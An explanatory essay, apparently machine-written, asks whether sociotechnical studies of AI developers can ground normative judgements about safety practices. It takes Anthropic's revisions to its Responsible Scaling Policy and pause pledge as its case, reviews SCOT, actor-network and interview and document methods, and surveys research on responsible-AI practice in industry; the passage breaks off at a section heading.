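# Can descriptive sociotechnical studies of AI development ground normative judgements about safety practices?

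## The question, the terms and one example

Sociotechnical studies of AI development are empirical accounts of how companies and research groups build AI systems. Researchers interview engineers, read company documents and watch people at work, and they treat people, organisations, rules and technical parts as one system. Some of these studies concern safety practices, meaning what a developer regularly does to prevent harm from its systems, such as testing a model before release, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, monitoring use and promising to pause. Most of this research belongs to or borrows from science and technology studies (STS), the empirical study of how science and technology are made and how they and society shape each other.

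Researchers have described how competition, careers, professional cultures and company language shape safety practices. Readers tend to draw conclusions from these descriptions. For example, someone who learns that a developer shortened its tests because a rival was about to release a product will probably think worse of the developer. It is less clear whether the description alone justifies that reaction or whether the reaction also depends on something the reader has added. The question here is what a true account of how a safety practice arose and how it works can contribute to judging whether the practice is acceptable.

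### The word "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" goes back to studies of British coal mines after the Second World War. Managers had introduced the longwall method, in which miners worked one long coal face with mechanical cutters and conveyors. Under older methods, a small group of men, who often chose their own workmates, did the whole job from cutting the coal to loading it. The longwall method divided the job among three shifts and gave each man a narrow task. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London reported that this arrangement caused strain, absence and friction between shifts, and reduced output. They blamed the poor fit between the machinery and the way managers had organised the men. Tavistock researchers later called the combination of machinery and work organisation a socio-technical system, and argued that designers should improve both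 together.

Trist and Bamforth also made recommendations, mainly that work groups should regain some autonomy. They hardly needed to defend the aims behind this advice, since managers and miners could both want more coal and less strain.

In AI policy, people mostly use "sociotechnical" to warn against looking at the software alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, called AI systems inherently socio-technical because social dynamics and human behaviour influence them. In the same year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" evaluation of AI safety, in which testers would examine what a model can do, then what happens when people use it, then its effects on wider society. A sociotechnical account of a safety practice applies the same idea to the developer. It covers both the test or threshold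 and the people who apply it, the rules they follow and the pressures on them.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For instance, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons needed the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were late, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

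The last edition to keep this approach was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Its summary restated a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The company wrote that if a model still in training proved as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote added that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

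Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. The demanding safeguards for future, more capable models now stand among the recommendations, and of these Anthropic wrote: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps two promises to delay development and deployment, both of which depend on competitors:

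- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own safeguards match theirs.

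"Highly capable" meant, in this version, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its staff had found the capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. The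 higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company wrote that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, had cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

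The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Another replied that employees had said exactly that more than a dozen times and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. The research institute GovAI pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause without lowering any safeguard already in force, a point that harsher critics tend to leave out.

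### What changed by December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 April it added that it might pause even outside the situations in the appendix. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, the wording is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a stated intention, weaker than the old "we will pause". The revisions also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

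In under five months, Anthropic twice changed its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. By July, it would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold would also be met if the company observed or expected AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

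In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Under version 3.4 of the policy, such a finding does not by itself oblige the company to stop, because both promises to delay also depend on competitors' positions.

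Anthropic did slow down somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI developers to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wrote that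 the new proposal amounted to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to delay models, it delayed one. A study of the company's safety practices would have to cover both its promises and its conduct, which can diverge.

### What happened, why, and whether it was acceptable

People who argue about this case are often arguing about different things. Some of the dispute is over what happened. Anyone who reads only the headline commitment of version 2.2 will think the company withdrew a firm promise, while someone who starts from its footnote may think it turned an exception into a rule. Reading the two texts settles much of this dispute, but not all of it, because no policy document records what employees told outsiders.

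Why it happened is harder to establish. Anthropic has given its reasons, but a company's published reasons may not be what caused its decision, or may leave some causes out. A researcher would want to know who inside the company first proposed the change and who resisted it, whether staff had ever expected to carry out a pause, and how much investors and customers influenced the decision. Answering these questions takes time and requires interviews and internal documents.

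Both inquiries produce descriptive claims, which state what is or was the case. Deciding whether Anthropic acted acceptably requires a normative judgement, which is a claim about what is acceptable, what is wrong or what ought to be done. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse in ordinary language. For example, "Anthropic removed the pledge" only describes an event, while "Anthropic betrayed its pledge" also condemns it. Acceptance and acceptability are similarly easy to confuse. A survey could establish acceptance, which is whether customers, employees and regulators put up with the new policy. Acceptability is whether the policy deserves to be put up with.

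Anthropic's defence contains both descriptive and normative claims. The company predicts that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused, and evidence could count for or against this. It also wrote that, from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is a claim about what should count. A critic could accept the prediction and still hold that a company is responsible first for the danger of its own models, or for keeping its word.

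Studies of AI development can help establish what happened and why. Scholars dispute what these studies contribute to the judgement of acceptability, and two traditions have shaped the dispute. In STS, constructivism is the view that facts and technologies are outcomes of social processes and could have turned out otherwise. A constructivist studying Anthropic's research threshold would ask who proposed each definition, which objections led to the revisions, and how one version came to count as the right one. The best-known method of this kind, the social construction of technology (SCOT), traces how social groups interpret an artefact until one interpretation becomes settled. Many constructivists pass no verdict on what they describe, and critics have accused them of a "normative deficit", meaning that they lack the means to evaluate it.

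Pragmatism is the older tradition of the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists treat beliefs and values as fallible tools that people test by using them to deal with problems. A pragmatist would ask what the threshold was for, whether it gave the company useful warning, and whether experience shows that the threshold, or even its aim, needs to change.

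### Two meanings of "ground"

Whether descriptions can "ground" judgements depends on how strongly we read "ground". On a strong reading, the description alone entails the verdict, so anyone who accepted the whole account of Anthropic's decision but rejected the verdict, whether "wrong" or "acceptable", would be contradicting themselves. Doubts about this usually start from David Hume's remark that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. The disagreement over Anthropic does not by itself refute the strong reading, because the parties also disagree about some of the facts.

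On the strong reading of "ground", a description of AI development entails a verdict about a safety practice. On the weak reading, the description supports the verdict together with a bridge premise, an evaluative statement that links the two, and the bridge premise does not support the verdict without the description.

Suppose someone holds that a company may abandon a safety promise only if keeping it would increase the total risk. They can't apply this principle to Anthropic without knowing how its competitors would have responded to a pause. Evidence that they would have raced ahead would support this defence of the decision, and good evidence that they would have slowed down too would remove it. A study of competition among AI developers could provide such evidence.

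The weak reading can also fail. Suppose someone else holds that a company must keep its public safety promises whatever its competitors do. That person needs to know what Anthropic promised and whether it kept its promise, so the testimony about the mast matters a good deal. But even a perfect explanation of the pressures that led the company to change its mind would not affect that person's verdict.

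## How researchers describe a safety practice as a social product

Researchers can borrow a method from the sociology of technology to explain why a company adopted or dropped a safety practice. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) sets out this method, now called the social construction of technology (SCOT), which the two sociologists developed from the history of the bicycle. They objected to historians who treated each design as a natural step towards a better one. In their model, several designs compete at once, and the historian must use the same kinds of cause to explain why some survived and others died out. They offered the model as a guide to what to look for and warned against forcing the data into it.

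### The bicycle

The researcher first identifies the relevant social groups. A group is relevant if the artefact means something to its members, even if they neither make nor use it. The members must all attach the same meaning to it, and if they don't, the researcher may need to divide the group. For the penny-farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the most obvious group was its riders, mostly young men with money and nerve who rode for sport. Pinch and Bijker added women, who by custom did not ride it, and "anti-cyclists", some of whom threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels.

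The next step is to record what the artefact means to each group. When these meanings differ, SCOT scholars say the artefact has interpretive flexibility. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, describes the Ordinary as two artefacts. Women saw it as the Unsafe machine, which caught their skirts and threw them off, while young men saw it as the Macho machine, good for impressing a lady. For Pinch and Bijker, a fault becomes a design problem only when some group regards it as one, so the groups' complaints affect what engineers build. The promoters of the air tyre, for example, wanted to reduce vibration on low-wheeled bicycles, but sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't consider vibration a problem, and many engineers thought the tyre ugly and likely to slip on muddy roads.

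The researcher then traces how the dispute settles, which Pinch and Bijker called closure. They described two kinds. In rhetorical closure, someone persuades a group that the problem has gone away. An advertisement for a bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. In closure by redefinition, a group accepts the artefact as the solution to a different problem. The air tyre was an anti-vibration device, but sporting cyclists and the public came to accept it as a way of going fast. Spectators laughed when a racing cyclist first used air tyres, but stopped when he outpaced everyone, and soon no serious racer rode anything else.

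Pinch and Bijker pointed out that this outcome wasn't logically necessary. Someone could have objected that speed isn't a bicycle's most important quality, or that a racing track is a poor test of performance on ordinary roads. On their account, the low-wheeled "safety bicycle" took from 1879 to 1898 to settle into a standard form with a chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

Closure shows that the relevant groups have accepted a solution, but leaves open whether the solution is acceptable. Pinch and Bijker wrote that a technical controversy can end without the problem being solved in the usual sense, as long as those groups see it as solved. Buyers could have believed the advertisement's claim that the Facile bicycle was safe and still been seriously injured riding it.

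Finally, the researcher relates all this to the wider society. Pinch and Bijker suggested that a group's social and political situation shapes its values, which in turn shape the meaning it gives an artefact. They said much less about this step than about the others. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, complained that the original method largely hid differences in power between groups, as if every group had an equal say in the design.

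### The same steps applied to the pledge to pause

SCOT scholars have studied technical standards as well as machines, so their method may also suit a pledge. Klein and Kleinman mention Donald MacKenzie's 1990 account of how people negotiated what "accuracy" meant for missiles, which is similar to negotiating what counts as a "dangerous capability". The application to Anthropic's pledge below draws only on public documents, and it illustrates the method rather than making a finding about the company.

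The relevant groups would include Anthropic's staff, its investors, rival developers, outside evaluators and governments. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had hoped the policy would work as an "internal forcing function". Staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and the growing workforce would see how much safeguards mattered. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although it had seemed to be "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to stop him steering towards the Sirens. If other employees told outsiders that the promise was binding, as one critic maintained, then the staff were more than one group by Pinch and Bijker's test.

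Outside evaluators and policy researchers also differed over the pledge. Some took it as a guarantee. The two researchers who wrote GovAI's analysis had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. They still valued the pledge, because it meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and because an actual pause would have been a credible warning.

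Rival developers could treat the policy as a model to copy. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", and GovAI counted eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. But rivals could also see a pause at Anthropic as a chance to get ahead, and in that case the pledge would put only Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic's leaders came to see it much this way. Futurism quoted the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". His remark is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders thought, but a researcher would have to ask the rivals what they would have done.

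Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to require safeguards from every developer. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks, but mainly for rules that make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They may have found the policy more useful as a template for disclosure than as a promise to stop. Investors' views are the hardest to determine, because neither Anthropic's announcement nor GovAI's analysis records them. They might have seen the pledge as a threat to revenue or as protection against a ruinous accident.

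A SCOT researcher would then list the problems that each group saw and the solutions on offer. GovAI described one that outsiders could easily miss. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI saw three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception for cases in which competitors lacked similar safeguards, or drop it and explain why. The first policy had a narrower exception, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version introduced the broader wording about competitors. Like the competing bicycles, these alternatives make the final version look less inevitable, and the researcher has to explain why Anthropic chose it.

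The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, resembles closure by redefinition. The original problem was how to stop Anthropic from building a model for which it lacked safeguards. Version 3.0 gave priority to the problem of keeping the combined risk from all developers low. A pause by one company solves the original problem but, if Anthropic was right about its rivals, does not solve the new one.

The dispute has probably not closed. Pinch and Bijker allowed that an artefact can stabilise for one group and not for another. GovAI's researchers wrote that their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative but that they became more positive as they studied it. Other critics stayed unconvinced, and Anthropic kept revising the text. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), Rosen questioned SCOT's idea of stabilisation by studying a similar case, a type of bicycle that manufacturers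 kept redesigning.

Power also affects how a debate ends. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) attributed the failure of the recumbent bicycle in the 1930s partly to a single "super actor" that helped shut down the discussion. The world cycling federation had excluded recumbents from its races in 1934. Anthropic could rewrite its policy without the consent of rivals, evaluators or governments, so a new text is weak evidence that these groups had come to agree.

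Internal evidence could also show that the rewrite wasn't a case of closure by redefinition. If Anthropic's leaders had given up on pausing before they started to argue from competition, then they used the new problem to justify a decision they had already made, so it can't explain why they made it.

To study the wider context, a researcher could start with the reasons Anthropic gave, such as the political climate in the United States. The researcher should check those reasons independently, since a company under criticism has an interest in showing that it had little choice. Klein and Kleinman would look for "rules of play", formal or informal, that give some actors more resources and options than others. For an AI developer, these rules might include who controls the supply of chips, what a board owes to shareholders, and whether a court would enforce a voluntary safety promise.

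### Actor-network theory

Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed actor-network theory in the 1980s. SCOT researchers look mainly at how groups of people interpret an artefact, whereas actor-network researchers study both people and things, and count anything that affects what happens as an actor. In Callon's best-known study, published in 1986, three marine scientists tried to restore the scallop stock in a French bay. Their plan needed local fishermen to support it and scallop larvae to attach themselves to collectors in the water. The larvae attached at first but not in later trials, some fishermen dredged up the protected scallops, and Callon described both failures in the same terms.

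Actor-network theorists also reject explanations of a technology that appeal to a ready-made "society". Latour argued that words such as "society" or "social forces" name something that still needs explaining. On this view, a researcher who writes that competition caused Anthropic to drop its pledge must also trace how competition affected the decision, for instance through a rival's release date, a table of test scores or a chip contract that someone brought to a meeting.

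Quick tests of biological knowledge were inconclusive, so Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A SCOT researcher would ask how different groups interpreted the results. An actor-network researcher would give the tests themselves a larger role and add that the trial's slowness helped change the policy. Without clear results, Anthropic had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

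Klein and Kleinman criticised Bijker's later view that technology and society form a "seamless web", arguing that it makes it impossible to tell causes from effects. They proposed that the researcher stop the process at a particular moment and ask what is affecting what. The same objection applies to actor-network theory, which treats people and things alike. Anyone who wants to judge a safety practice has a further reason to separate the parts of the network. A slow trial and a hurried manager may both help to explain why a company released a model, but only the manager can be held responsible for the release.

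### How researchers gather the evidence

Participant observation gives the closest view. The researcher spends months or years among the people under study, attends their meetings and writes field notes. Latour spent about two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute before he and Steve Woolgar published *Laboratory Life* in 1979. At an AI developer, an observer could note who brings up a worrying test result, who has the authority to delay a release and how often they use it. The observer then codes the notes by giving each relevant passage a short label, such as "appeals to deadline" or "skips test". Comparing passages with the same label may show that they belong to a broader theme or that the label covers several different things. The result is an account of what people usually do, which may differ from the written procedure.

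The main obstacle is access. Developers have commercial reasons to keep observers out, and those that guard their models against theft also have security reasons. A developer that admits an observer may choose which team they study or ask to review the text before publication. People may behave more carefully while being observed, and an observer who depends on their goodwill, or comes to like them, may write about them more gently. Two years spent observing one company also reveal little about the others.

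Interviews are easier to arrange. Bijker recommended finding the relevant groups by "rolling a snowball", in which the researcher interviews a few people, asks them who else matters and then interviews those people. More commonly, researchers set criteria and recruit people who meet them. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what they think of studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

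The team drew up a codebook, a list of labels and their definitions, from its research questions and revised it as new themes appeared in the interviews. One author wrote the first version, two others coded the material independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes. One interviewee complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric". The team reported this with other remarks about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Six of the 17 interviewees appear under that theme. Such a result shows that a concern exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is among AI researchers in general.

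Bo and colleagues acknowledged that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in research with human participants. The sample was also narrow in other ways. About 91% of the survey respondents were in North America or Europe, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. This matters less for a study of a research field, but a study of how companies decide on releases would need a very different sample. The authors also disclosed that they were experts in the kind of research whose standing they were investigating. Readers can take that into account, although disclosing it doesn't remove its influence.

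Confidentiality agreements can distort a sample of company employees still more. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce these promises. An interviewer who finds only people willing to talk can't know how the others' accounts would have changed the findings. Serving executives may talk readily but give the same answers as their press office. Kaplan's remark to TIME shows how a company leader justified the decision in public. To learn how his company reached it, an interviewer would have to ask about particular meetings and rejected options, then check the answers against emails or other people's memories.

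Researchers without access to a company can still study its documents. Document analysis establishes what the company wrote and when, for example by comparing successive versions of a policy. Discourse analysis examines how the wording makes some options seem natural and others unreasonable. A researcher might code every sentence about pausing as unconditional, conditional on rivals' actions or unclear, then compare the proportions across versions. This would show how the promise changed in the text that outsiders could read.

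Even a single sentence can be hard to code. In the original wording that PC Gamer quoted, the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. One coder could call this a firm requirement, while another could stress the word "implicitly". Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had the same difficulty with an earlier text on such commitments, which promised delay "if needed". One admitted that the text was not explicit about one company pausing alone, but thought it would be strange to read an unstated exception into it for cases where others did not delay.

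Documents also mix their writers' words with the views of the people they describe. Futurism wrote that Anthropic's leaders had come to regard the old commitment as "an unneeded chain around its foot". The metaphor is the journalist's, but a careless researcher could code it as the company's own language. Companies write their policies with critics, customers and regulators in mind, and the discarded drafts, which might reveal more, seldom become public.

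Content analysis applies coding to a larger and more strictly defined body of text, often research papers. The researcher decides which papers to include, for instance every paper on AI safety at certain conferences over five years, and writes a codebook. Two or more people then code the same papers separately. The output is a set of counts, such as the share of papers that mention a possible harm. To check whether the coders applied the rules in the same way, researchers often calculate Cohen's kappa:

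κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people code 200 sentences from company policies as "binding" or "conditional" and agree on 170, so pₒ is 0.85. If each of them labels 70% of the sentences "binding", pₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.27 / 0.42, or about 0.64, which is noticeably lower than the raw agreement of 0.85.

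A high kappa shows that the coders were consistent, but they could still share a mistaken idea of what makes a promise binding. Counts of published papers leave out what companies keep private and what researchers chose not to study. Bo and colleagues gave this as a reason for questioning researchers directly, since a review of published work can't show why someone avoided a method. The methods therefore work best together, and differences between what people write, say and do may be a study's most useful finding.

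### Where values enter the description

Researchers make evaluative choices before they reach any verdict, beginning with where to look. They could study safety practices in the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, among the sales staff who promise release dates, or among the contractors who read disturbing text to train the filters. Each choice implies a view about whose safety matters and where it is at risk. Convenience also affects the choice. Anthropic published a detailed promise, so researchers can compare its conduct with its words. A company that never promised to pause may escape attention because it has no such promise to break.

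The choice of groups is harder to get right. Klein and Kleinman pointed out that the snowball method tends to miss people who had no part in the process, because the participants may not think of them. The method also doesn't produce one definitive list. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker explained the bicycle mainly through two groups of potential buyers, but in a 1995 book Bijker gave manufacturers a larger role and also discussed Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Bijker's answer to the problem of missing groups was that researchers should use their judgement. SCOT's own definition makes the problem worse in the case of the pledge, because a group is relevant only if the artefact means something to its members. People who have never heard of Anthropic's policy therefore don't count, even though a pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI model could kill them. A researcher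 who includes them relies on the view that people at risk matter whether or not they took part in the dispute.

The terms researchers use also carry values. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared research communities that work on AI "safety", on "fair" machine learning and on "autonomy" in systems that people help to control. The communities broadly agreed that good systems should be safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision, but they differed on what these words meant for a system's design. Dean and colleagues suggested treating the names as metaphors. In their account, AI safety researchers ask whether a system can learn every possible human preference, while fairness researchers ask how to turn the standards that institutions already use into procedures for a computer. Someone who adopts the AI safety community's idea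 of safety may therefore leave discrimination by a model out of a study of "safety practices" without arguing that it matters less.

The words used for a single event can be just as loaded. GovAI called the exception in Anthropic's old policy an "escape clause", which suggests avoiding an obligation, whereas "competitor provision" would suggest ordinary planning.

Such choices don't make a study false. Two interviewers, one worried about broken promises and the other about reckless rivals, could ask the same employees whether anyone had ever prepared for a pause, and they should get the same answer. They may then differ over whether to report that answer and whether to call what happened in February 2026 a revision or a retreat. One way to test how much a judgement depends on the wording is to describe the event again in the other side's preferred terms. If the company looks guilty only in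 the first version, the judgement came from the wording.

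## What studies of AI developers and their field have found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the widest survey of how companies handle the risks of AI. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns, so the review covers far more than the tests for catastrophic risk in a policy like Anthropic's. It includes only studies that involved people who work on AI in industry, and excludes papers that only proposed a tool and case studies without human participants.

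Most of the 161 studies rely on people's own accounts of their work, so the review is much better evidence of what practitioners say than of what they do. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people and questions them while they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

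### Obstacles inside companies

More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than building and releasing products. Practitioners described understaffed teams, insecure jobs and timetables set by other teams. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said short deadlines left time for only a superficial check for bias. Others met resistance from managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

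More than 100 papers found that the available tools and guidelines were too abstract for daily use. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, firms struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners also lacked expertise. In a 2023 study, many of them ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some of the results to defend the model as fair. A manager who saw only the final report could easily have believed the team had tested the model thoroughly.

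Deng and colleagues found progress too. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for unfair outcomes, and those who had often did so on their own initiative. Studies after 2023 more often described established procedures, and some companies had made good documentation part of their employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners thought that people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

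Most of the evidence of progress comes from comparing different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may be due to who took part. The repeated interviews avoid this problem but still record impressions. Practitioners may also have learned from new privacy and AI laws what a responsible company is supposed to say.

The obstacles are better supported, although a count of "more than 120 papers" doesn't measure what share of companies neglect the work. Specialists in responsible AI have an interest in reporting that their teams need more money. But engineers, designers and policy staff made similar complaints over six years, so the pattern is hard to attribute to a few disappointed specialists.

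Deng and colleagues attributed the lack of staff and time to companies' pursuit of profit and speed. The practitioners' accounts fit this explanation. Start-ups, which often struggle to survive, gave the work even less support than large companies did, and leaders became more willing to pay for it when customers asked for it or regulation was coming. But the participants in most studies were engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers, and few studies included executives or company lawyers. The explanation of why managers withheld resources therefore comes largely from staff who needed those resources.

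The team also warned of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that hardly change its products. They based this warning partly on research into how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, and claimed only that something similar may have begun in AI.

They advised companies to make risk checks part of launch decisions and to give someone explicit responsibility for the results. They thought regulators should rely less on standard forms and should ask companies to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. This advice assumes that responsible-AI work deserves more support, which interviews alone can't establish.

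The sample limits how far the findings apply. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many studies included Americans, about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but Western participants clearly dominate. Only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. The reviewers were also insiders. Five of the nine worked at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI, and all nine had published studies that met their own inclusion criteria.

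### The shortage of evidence from frontier developers

By August 2025, researchers had published little about responsible-AI work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Most of the 161 studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict an outcome. Deng and colleagues urged researchers to study frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They were unsure whether the findings about expertise, documentation and management would hold at these companies.

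Few peer-reviewed studies of people inside frontier developers therefore existed at the review's cutoff. Later work may have added some, and the companies have also changed. Only six months after the cutoff, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The review also excluded journalism, leaked documents and former employees' public statements, which give outsiders some information beyond the systematic research.

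Findings from other companies suggest what to look for. If deadlines cut short tests for bias at an ordinary software company, a researcher should ask whether they also cut short tests for biological knowledge at a frontier developer. They might not, since a company that presents safety as its reason for existing may give its safety staff more authority than a bank gives its fairness team. But competition between frontier developers could make a delay much more expensive for them than for the bank. Without evidence from inside Anthropic, applying the general pattern to its decision is guesswork.

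Deng and colleagues pointed to a field study by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, one of the review's authors, to show that long fieldwork with practitioners is possible. Passi and Barocas observed that teams often neglected fairness when they first decided what problem a system should solve, which a survey about the final tests would probably have missed.

Another possible source is the outside organisations that test frontier models before release. These evaluators see information that the public doesn't, but Deng and colleagues doubted the independence of work that the company commissions or pays for. The evaluators also mostly examine models, so even a thorough report may leave out how managers decided to release the model.

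### How companies define safety in public

De, Lima and Zou presented *What Is Safety?*, a study of how companies discuss the safety of generative AI, in 2026 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They treated the meaning of "safety" as a question of power as well as engineering.

The choice of definition affects the companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Silva and Oduro (2026) noted in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a company could find that its model treats Black housing applicants worse than white applicants without its framework requiring additional safeguards. The chip maker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA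 lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" among its risks and refers serious cases to an independent ethics committee.

This comparison shows what most companies left out of one type of document. They may have other policies on discrimination, and the law may already forbid it. Silva and Oduro argued that the omission has wider effects, because the frameworks influence which tests researchers build and which projects receive funding. The wording of the frameworks can't prove this causal claim.

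### The community around the developers

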